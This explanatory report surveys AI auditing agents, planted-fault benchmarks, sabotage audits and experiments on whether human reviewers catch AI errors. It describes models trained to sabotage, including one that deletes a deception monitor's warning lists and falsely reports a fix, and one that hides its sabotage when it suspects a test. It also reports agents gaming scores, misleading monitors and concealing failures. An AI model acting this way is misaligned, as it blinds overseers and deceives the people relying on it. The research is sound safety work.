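Nobody has a complete list of a new AI model's faults, so if an auditing agent (an AI system that investigates another model on its own) reports finding none, the developer cannot tell whether there were any to find. Testers therefore train a model to do something undesirable, such as favouring one country's interests in policy discussions, and train it not to admit this. They then check whether an auditor can find the planted fault without being told what it is.

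Anthropic ran an early test of this kind, a "blind auditing game", with people as the auditors. One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective. Four other teams investigated the model by studying its training data, behaviour and internal activity, and three found the objective. Four teams are too few to estimate the success rate well, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The same people cannot play the game again because they know the answer. An AI agent can start from the same state hundreds of times, so testers can measure how often it succeeds and whether a new tool helps.

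### Anthropic's three auditing agents

In July 2025 Anthropic published tests of three auditing agents. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the agents do different jobs and that the researchers devised a test environment for each.

The investigator carries out an open-ended inquiry in which it can chat with the model under test (the target), search the target's training data and use interpretability tools, which translate some of a model's internal activity into terms people can read. In one run, these tools suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this by questioning the target. The researchers gave the investigator the model that the four human teams had studied.

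A researcher names a behaviour for the evaluation agent to test, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agent designs a test of how often a model behaves that way, writes the code, runs the test and analyses the results. The red-teaming agent, which is not told what behaviour to look for, holds hundreds of conversations with the target model in parallel and collects those that look worrying.

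| Agent | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Uncovering the hidden goal | 13% of single runs, 42% when another agent pooled many runs |
| Evaluation agent | Building a test that tells models with a planted behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Bringing planted behaviours to light | 7 of 10 behaviours |

Anthropic tried pooling runs because the investigator tends to fixate on its first hypothesis. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. If the pool held many more than four runs, then either the runs tended to fail together or the pooling agent often missed the right answer among the wrong ones. Both measured success rates may be too high because Anthropic used this game while developing the investigator,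 although the researchers took precautions against this.

The evaluation agent failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. A person had already decided what the agent should look for, which is a large part of an audit. The red-teaming agent's score also depends on human work, because a person has to decide which of its many potentially worrying transcripts reveal a real problem.

Only the evaluation agent's score accounts for false alarms. The other two scores count faults found in altered models, so they don't show how often the agents would report a serious fault in a sound model.

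### AuditBench

One hidden goal and ten behaviours are a small basis for general conclusions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56 target models, all made from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

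The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of investigation, it made ten predictions about the planted behaviour, and an AI classifier checked whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Adding the best tool raised this to 58.0%. In that setup, a second model writes the beginnings of many texts, the target continues them outside the usual chat format, and the agent reads the results. When the agent had to write the beginnings itself, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs, and its success rate was no higher than with chat alone.

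Some tools made the agent perform worse. One altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the target then reported faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the agent had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems, and an interpretability tool pointed to the formats used in programming competitions. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for faked solutions.

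Success also depended heavily on the fault. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one version of the targets it identified a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, 16 runs would have a 64% chance of including at least one success, but the developer would have to find the correct prediction among 160.

People chose and defined the behaviours. A developer using such an agent would have to investigate its predictions. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms well, partly because every target has a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the original Llama model may have quirks of its own, so a prediction counted as wrong could still describe a real problem.

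### Petri and the person who reads the transcripts

Anthropic's work on these agents led to Petri, an auditing tool it released in October 2025. A person writes or approves a short "seed" instruction describing what to explore. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools the target tries to use. A judge model then summarises the transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception. People also choose what the judge scores and decide what to do about the results.

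The seeds limit what Petri can find. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with 106 standard seeds, many of them about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and gave their agent summaries of the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. The agent's success rate was 35.5% without the summaries and 30.9% with them. With the summaries, it identified a target's tendency to agree with users' mistakes more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but a target's concern for animal welfare less often (37, down from 60). Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents rarely raised.

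Anthropic audits new models before release with an internal version of Petri, and has cited these audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage its work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lighter version of the audit would detect a saboteur. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two others without such training. They ran Petri on all five, using about 700 seeds and 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in the real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

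Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97%, and gave each of the other two less than 50%. Someone guessing at random would classify all five correctly one time in 32, but Bowman also found clear examples of sabotage in the transcripts. In one, a saboteur was supposed to fix a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for signs of deception. It deleted the program's lists of warning signs, which stopped the crashes but disabled the monitoring, and reported that the problem was fixed.

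Petri's overall report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts had almost always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of them. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.07, which is easy to miss when all the models occasionally misbehave in other ways. Bowman caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

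Treutlein and colleagues point out that the averages could have distinguished the saboteurs from the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. But the two models without sabotage training also misbehaved more than the released version, so a test based on that comparison could have flagged all five. The scores also depend on which seeds the testers use, and Treutlein and colleagues consider them meaningful only for comparing models. A developer therefore couldn't set a fixed pass mark for Petri to apply.

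Google DeepMind's system looks for sabotage that nobody planted. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) ran Gemini models through 17 simulated deployments that gave the models a reason to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of these cases to overeagerness, where a model pursued a goal too hard or got carried away with playing a role. A second agent runs targeted experiments to find the causes of the misbehaviour. Somebody still has to decide whether a deleted file, for example, is sabotage or overeagerness, and an authority that cares about intent would want to see those cases. Because nobody planted a fault, the 2–3% rate cannot show how much misbehaviour Gram missed.

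### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A fault that researchers train into a model over a short period may be easier to find than one that emerges by accident during months of training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may apply to their own target models, and cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity.

Some of the successes in *AuditBench* seem to depend on traces of the planting. One target model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely noticed this until a tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation. The target then wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users did in its training conversations. With this clue, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In a sample audit report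 that Anthropic published, the investigator recommends closer analysis of more than 630 references to fictional studies. Testers sometimes plant a fault by training a model on invented documents, so these references may be traces of the planting that a naturally arising fault would probably not leave.

How a fault is planted also affects the success rate. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest targets. These targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and then learned not to confess by imitating answers with the confession removed. The rate was 22.2% for targets that had learned from example conversations and whose later training had also penalised confessions. On these harder targets, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type is closer to a natural fault, or whether a natural fault would be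 harder to find than either.

The target may also notice the test. One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment received an unauthorised order to release another AI model. In its written reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and considered whether the order was a test, in which case refusing might earn it more freedom for later sabotage. It then refused. The auditor could read this reasoning, but the refusal alone would have looked like good behaviour.

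Running more conversations would be an inefficient way to deal with this. Suppose a model sabotages 2% of the tasks it classifies as real, but correctly classifies 99% of test conversations as tests and behaves perfectly in them. In 2,100 test conversations, it would misclassify about 21 as real and commit sabotage in 0.4 of them on average. About two in three audits of this size would therefore contain no sabotage.

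*Gram* provides some evidence on whether Gemini models behaved well because they recognised the simulations as tests. If so, more realistic simulations should have produced more misbehaviour. Lindner and colleagues found that making the simulations more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave usually brought the misbehaviour rate close to zero. This is reassuring about the models' ordinary behaviour, but removing the nudges may explain much of the drop, and a model might still recognise the more realistic version as a test.

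The developers mainly reply by claiming less and testing more widely. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that their audit would catch a current Claude model that sabotaged Anthropic openly. They did not train their saboteur models to hide sabotage from auditors or to behave well during tests, and they suggest both for further work. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying each auditing tool on target models made in several ways, because a benchmark with only one type of target could create false confidence. They also describe an earlier game in which auditors who could only converse with the targets failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

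Auditing agents have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several of the behaviours that the company described when it released Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state into which the model tended to drift. This counts against a claim, made in a grant application on the funding website Manifund, that tools like Petri do not find new categories of misbehaviour. But a list of discoveries can't show what percentage of natural faults the agent finds, because the number it missed is unknown. A developer could estimate this percentage by running its auditors on older models whose faults came to light only after release. This would test the auditors on known faults that nobody had planted, although it would leave out any faults that nobody has noticed yet.

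### AI researchers that repair known faults

Testers can also use models with known faults to see whether an AI can repair them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this task to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The study covers ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and disclosure of private information. The agents worked on small open models that already had these failures to some degree.

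For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and applied it to the target for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the target on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The score for each benchmark is the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

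fraction closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raised a score from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. The overall result is the geometric mean of these fractions, so it is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 53% but an overall result of 0%. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the target's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

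According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each failure, the target trained with the top method also outscored the untrained target on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This second test matters because the agents were competing to raise a score, and Chen and colleagues found that improving a target on only one benchmark did not produce a fix that worked elsewhere.

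Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. The participants spent up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, the summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. These figures compare the best AI method, averaged over several runs, with the average human proposal. According to Anthropic, the best AI method is only 20% ahead of the best human one.

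The contest was also unequal because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the people could not. Each reported AI score was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good, and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the one with the highest score would appear about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

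AI models supervised much of the work. One monitor read each agent's code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's paper. Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans.

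The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. Planted examples would better test how much the monitor misses. *SLEIGHT-Bench*, which Anthropic lists among its work of May 2026, does this with transcripts written to exploit the blind spots of AI monitors.

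In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full safety training. Petri scores were used both to guide the search and to make this comparison, so the result is weaker evidence of a real repair than success on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

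The study's claims became more modest between versions. The first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, contrasted judging a fix by an "objective benchmark" with relying on a fallible human. The revised version dropped "reliably" from the title and referred to benchmarks chosen in advance, some of which use an AI judge. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, and that the agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

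### Labels that are correct but misleading

All these tests reduce a long record of what an AI did to a short label, such as "found the fault", "cheated" or "sabotage: 9". The study by Adeniji and colleagues, whose "re-check" reports agreed so poorly with human reviewers, examined how much can go wrong at this step. The researchers gave AI agents arithmetic problems and a calculator rigged to return a wrong answer 15% of the time. They recorded the right answer, the calculator's answer and the answer the agent used.

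In one case the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3. The agent continued with 6, without comment and without using the calculator again, and solved the problem. The program that looked for re-checks correctly reported none, since its rule counted only repeated calculations, but a reader might conclude that the agent had trusted a faulty tool. Such silent corrections made up between 10% and 85% of the cases the researchers could decide, depending on the model. The program also commonly reported a re-check when an agent had repeated a calculation only because it was stuck in a loop.

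Faults in the test equipment can also look like faults in the model. One model scored only 52% on a set of chemistry problems with no planted errors. The server had garbled many of the model's tool requests, and the model scored 97% on the problems where the server worked properly.

The chemistry problems also show that good results on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones. On arithmetic, three models repeated 41–70% of the calculations the calculator had got wrong. None did so on the chemistry problems, where the numbers were too awkward to check mentally. When a database gave the agents a wrong value, they used it in 681 of the 702 cases the researchers could judge. An authority that had tested these agents only on arithmetic would have greatly overestimated how often they check their tools.

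Adeniji and colleagues studied fixed rules from their own test system, so their error rates do not apply to Petri's judge or to the classifier in *AuditBench*, but their remedy could. They recommend publishing each label with its evidence, and stating whether the question made sense for that record, whether something cut the run short and whether a person has corrected the label. Labels also depend on the version of the labelling program. When they improved the program that traced what happened to wrong answers, the number of cases it could not decide for one model fell from 56 out of 155 to 6, although the records had not changed.

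## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

If an exam board has an AI mark its scripts, a person will usually approve the marks before the board issues them. This protects candidates only if the reviewer notices when a mark is wrong. Experimenters can measure how often reviewers notice errors by giving them AI output that contains errors the experimenters know about.

### Automation bias

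Researchers in aviation first described automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should have corrected it. People may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

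The experimenters had made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The figures also compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without any advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience protected them better than it had the mammogram readers, though the groups were very small.

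Warning people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from accepting its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice despite such a warning. The problem also occurs with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a recent model showed automation bias in their diagnoses.

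Results from ordinary clinical work may be less worrying. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers reading doctors' notes did no better than chance at telling which patients had used a chatbot before the consultation, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

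People also reject good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an experiment in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. A reviewer can therefore make results worse. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 10,000 marks wrong. A reviewer corrects half of these but wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 correct marks. There are now 149 wrong marks, 50 she missed and 99 she introduced.

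### What people miss when an agent does the work

A radiologist can look at a mammogram and form her own view. An AI agent's result is harder to check when the agent has taken dozens of steps to reach it, because a mistake may be in any of them.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent fault, which passed the checks but broke a requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

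Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An authority therefore can't identify doubtful approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Time was a better guide to whether participants dealt with the silent fault. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they did and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. They also spent a larger part of the successful tasks without typing, which fits with reading and thinking. An authority that monitored reviewers by counting clicks could easily mistake the most careful ones for idle.

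Participants caught 18 of 35 silent faults in the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, up from 10 of 36 in the first half. Practice and feedback may both have helped. A visible failure had a shorter effect. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Few participants had a correct task in between, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

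*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on whether seeing an agent's steps helps people find its errors. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its plan and actions as it works, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent as it was. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right answer. Everyone could read the full account, but participants found it long and repetitive.

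The second study tried three shorter ways of presenting the agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a written explanation with links to the supporting screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family wanted no guest passes.

| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
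|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this, since visiting the right website and opening the right page looks sensible even if the agent then misreads the page. However, each presentation had its own three questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference.

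The new interface in the third study combined the checklist with the full account and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with the new interface and half with the old. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new and 73% with the old. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole gain came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers.

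They did find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met raised their confidence. A board that judged the interface by its reviewers' speed and confidence would have concluded that it worked.

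*From Review to Reuse* (2026) reports results more favourable to showing the agent's steps. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office tasks, such as screening CVs. With only the chat window and the output, they judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions whether the agent had completed the task. When they could also open a diagram of the work, inspect each step's inputs and outputs, and rerun steps, they were right in 15 of 23.

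All of these tasks contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 23 out of 23. The study therefore measures how often people catch errors, but not how often they would reject good work.

The type of error may explain why a diagram helped here while the flowchart did so badly in the other experiment. In one task, a mistake in the instructions sent two groups of news articles to each other's destinations. The diagram showed this directly, and 5 of 6 participants caught it, compared with 1 of 6 without the diagram. In another task, the agent took the right step but got its content wrong, accepting a fictional place on a CV as a location in Europe. The diagram hardly helped with this error, which 3 of 6 participants caught with it and 2 of 6 without it.

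### Reviewers who see only the result

In *From Review to Reuse*, people who inspected only the output judged it correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the instructions, did so in 17 of 23. Participants chose how to check, so the gap may exist because better reviewers chose to compare sources.

A reviewer who sees that a result is wrong may still not know what to correct. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) had a coding agent build a three-dimensional scene with a house, some trees and one or two cars. A human evaluator commented on a picture of the scene without seeing the code. In 30 runs, with instructions of varying detail, the agent never produced a scene that met all four criteria. In every run, objects overlapped or the agent failed to place them.

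In one series of runs, the program treated the ground as an obstacle. Every position for a tree then counted as a collision, and the program ran out of time before placing any. The evaluator reported missing trees. The agent changed the program and the trees appeared, but the new version no longer checked for collisions with the house, so objects overlapped. When the evaluator reported this, the agent went back to checking everything, including the ground. The researchers then added one instruction to leave the ground out of the collision checks, and the agent succeeded within three rounds in all three tests.

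This was one task with one evaluator, who could see that the scenes were wrong, so it provides evidence about correcting errors but not about noticing them. The same difficulty could arise in marking. An examiner who sees that an essay deserves 31 marks rather than 21 can correct that mark, but unless she knows what misled the AI, the board can't tell which other essays the AI has undermarked.

Busy people nevertheless tend to check only the results. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use agents. Some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, because agent-written code was difficult to read. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. The silent faults in *Looks Fine to Me* were designed to get past this kind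 of check.

### Pointing reviewers to the decisions that need checking

A reviewer who can't read everything could let software choose what she reads. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as monitors that look for an agent's consequential decisions and the evidence for them. One example of such a decision is when an agent is supposed to score answers by exact match but gives credit for similar meaning instead. The program still runs and passes its tests, but the scores no longer measure exact matches.

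The researchers made three kinds of test. In the first, they deleted requirements from a task description, and the monitor had to identify what the software did where the requirements were missing. In the second, they made 500 changes that altered what software did without causing any existing test to fail. The third used real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent did, and the monitor was given only the record from before the objection.

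Sun and colleagues also built a tool that groups the scattered evidence into a map of what the agent did, with links to the original records. The tool helped most of the models, but no model's F1 score on the deleted requirements went much above 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.5 without it. On the real sessions, no model scored above 0.61 on any of the three measures.

The benchmark scored the monitors but did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors when using the tool, though five worked examples illustrate how it might help them. Guidance can also narrow a search. For example, summaries from Petri led an auditing agent to neglect faults it had usually found without them. If a monitor flags 20 decisions and misses the one that matters, a reviewer may check the 20 carefully and think she has finished. An authority could also have her read a few randomly chosen unflagged decisions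 to learn what the monitor misses.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many governments let algorithms help make decisions about people, provided that an official oversees the algorithm. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that such rules can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, so the rules offer little protection. Yet the official's presence makes the algorithm look safe, which helps an agency introduce a tool it could not otherwise defend. The official may also be blamed for an error she had little chance of catching. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

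The experiments above support his premise that people often miss errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which participants were given a risk score. They anchored on the score, so it did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

Field trials in public administration are rarer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes one research project as the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments with judges. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with an algorithm in child protection. Such trials can show whether decisions change or improve when officials see a score. But researchers can hardly give officials false scores about real defendants or children, so laboratory experiments remain the main way to count how many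 wrong outputs people catch.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it often fails because organisations design it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists conditions for making oversight work. Reviewers must know that they may overrule the system, and their training should include cases it is known to get wrong. They need to see its confidence and limits when they decide, and overruling it must not harm their careers.

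A scenario in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) shows how an organisation using Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers, could fail the last condition. The public register of algorithms stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision. But a caseworker who disagrees with Avola might be short of time and have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check, while one who agrees would not need to write anything. The scenario came from a discussion of how the system could go wrong, not from observing caseworkers. An agency could reduce the incentive to agree by also asking for reasons in a random selection of cases where the caseworker agreed.

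Green's demand and his critics' reply both make it necessary to test whether reviewers catch enough errors under the conditions in which they will work. A board that has measured this can answer Green, but his objection fully applies to a board that has only written a reviewer into its procedures. So far, the experiments give little reason to assume that such a reviewer would catch even half of the subtle errors.

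### Five ways to design a review

The designs below differ in what the reviewer does and therefore in which errors she can catch. They can be combined.

| Design | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer judges before seeing the AI's answer | A full human assessment of every case reviewed | Errors that she and the AI both make |
| A second person independently assesses a random sample | A full assessment of each sampled case, and someone to settle differences | Individual errors outside the sample |
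| The authority mixes in known errors | Preparing realistic errors and removing them afterwards | Types of error that nobody planted |
| The AI links each claim to its source | Time to open and read the sources | Evidence the AI left out or never looked for |
| The reviewer checks the method as well as the result | A readable record, and reviewers who can follow it | Mistakes inside a step that looks reasonable |

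A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer can't anchor on it, but she may still give up a correct judgement once she sees it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then saw an AI's output and could revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the AI's output showed something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. A board can keep correct judgements from being lost this way by recording the reviewer's first judgement and sending any large difference from the AI's answer to a third person, as exam boards do when an AI checks human markers.

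Independent assessment of a random sample removes the same influence with less work, because people assess only some of the cases. It estimates how many errors there are but does not help a candidate whose script is not in the sample. On long essays, where examiners often disagree with each other, somebody must also decide which differences between the examiner's mark and the AI's count as AI errors.

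An exam board can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some errors itself. Suppose it adds 60 scripts with deliberately wrong marks to a batch, and reviewers catch 45 of them, or 75%. They also find 90 real errors. If real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, the batch contained about 90 / 0.75 = 120 real errors, and about 30 remain. With only 60 planted scripts, the number remaining could be anywhere from about 15 to 50.

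This estimate is much too optimistic if real errors are harder to notice than planted ones. If reviewers notice real errors at half the rate, 37.5%, the batch contained 240 of them and 150 remain. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share noticed ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, which shows how much the choice of planted errors can matter. A board could reduce the problem by planting copies of the AI's own past mistakes that other checks revealed.

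Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. Detection dropped after one correct task, which suggests that reminders would have to be frequent, but no experiment described here tested planted errors as a routine part of review. Reviewers may come to resent being tested, or learn to recognise the planted scripts and check the rest less carefully. The board would also need a reliable way to remove the false marks before it issues any results.

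Links to sources let a reviewer check a claim without repeating the whole search. They help reviewers catch invented or misread evidence, such as a fatality rate that the cited paper doesn't contain. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, however, participants using links still misjudged almost half of the wrong answers. Some took the presence of evidence as a reason to accept the answer, and others did not open every screenshot. One participant objected that links confine the reviewer to the path the agent took. In a systematic review, the AI could quote every source accurately and still miss the largest trial, and someone would have to rerun part of the search to discover the omission.

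A reviewer who checks the method can catch this kind of omission by asking which databases the AI searched and what it excluded. She can also find the cause of an error, which Wang and Wang's evaluator could not do. In *From Review to Reuse*, participants had the highest success rate when they examined both the output and the diagram and compared them with other information. They were right in 11 of 13 such sessions. Participants who read the diagram without checking the output were right in neither of their two sessions.

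This kind of review is possible only if the developer keeps and releases the record, and most of the developers in the survey by Ding and colleagues had not released one. The record must also be true. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. An automatic log from the surrounding software, such as a list of the files an agent opened, is better evidence than the agent's own account.

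An exam board would probably do best to start by having examiners mark a random sample of scripts without seeing the AI's marks. This would estimate the AI's error rate without its marks influencing the examiners. The board could then plant errors among the remaining marks to test whether the people who approve them catch mistakes. A systematic review or safety audit produces one large report instead of thousands of scripts, so sampling reports makes little sense. The authority could sample individual steps or claims, but someone would also need to examine the method as a whole, because correct steps can still rest on a bad assumption.

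### When assessors stop assessing

All of these designs depend on people who can do the assessment themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who described themselves as beginners in Python caught 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A board therefore could not make up for a shortage of good examiners by hiring people who are good at using AI.

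Automation may itself cause such a shortage. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and are less prepared to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI agents, citing studies that link long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to notice when something looks wrong.

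*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and some of the evidence it cites is only indirectly relevant. For example, one study found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that examiners who use AI become worse at marking. A direct test would measure how well examiners mark unaided before and after a year of approving AI marks, and compare them with a group that continued to mark as usual.

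A decline in examiners' skill would be hard for the board to notice. Less skilled examiners would probably overrule the AI less often, and the board might take the rising agreement as a sign that the AI had improved. The board also tests new models against examiners' marks, so those tests would become easier to pass if examiners' judgement drifted towards the AI's.

New examiners are a separate problem, because they have no earlier skill to preserve. People now become senior examiners after years of marking ordinary scripts, which is the work the AI would take over. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and setting up procedures to preserve their skills in the field. Regular marking without AI would help examiners build and keep those skills, and a board that already has people mark a random sample blind could use the same scripts for practice. But a sample large enough for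 the statistics may give examiners far too little practice. For example, 60 examiners sharing 300 scripts would mark only five each.

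## Regulators, exam programmes and clinics that already use AI assessment

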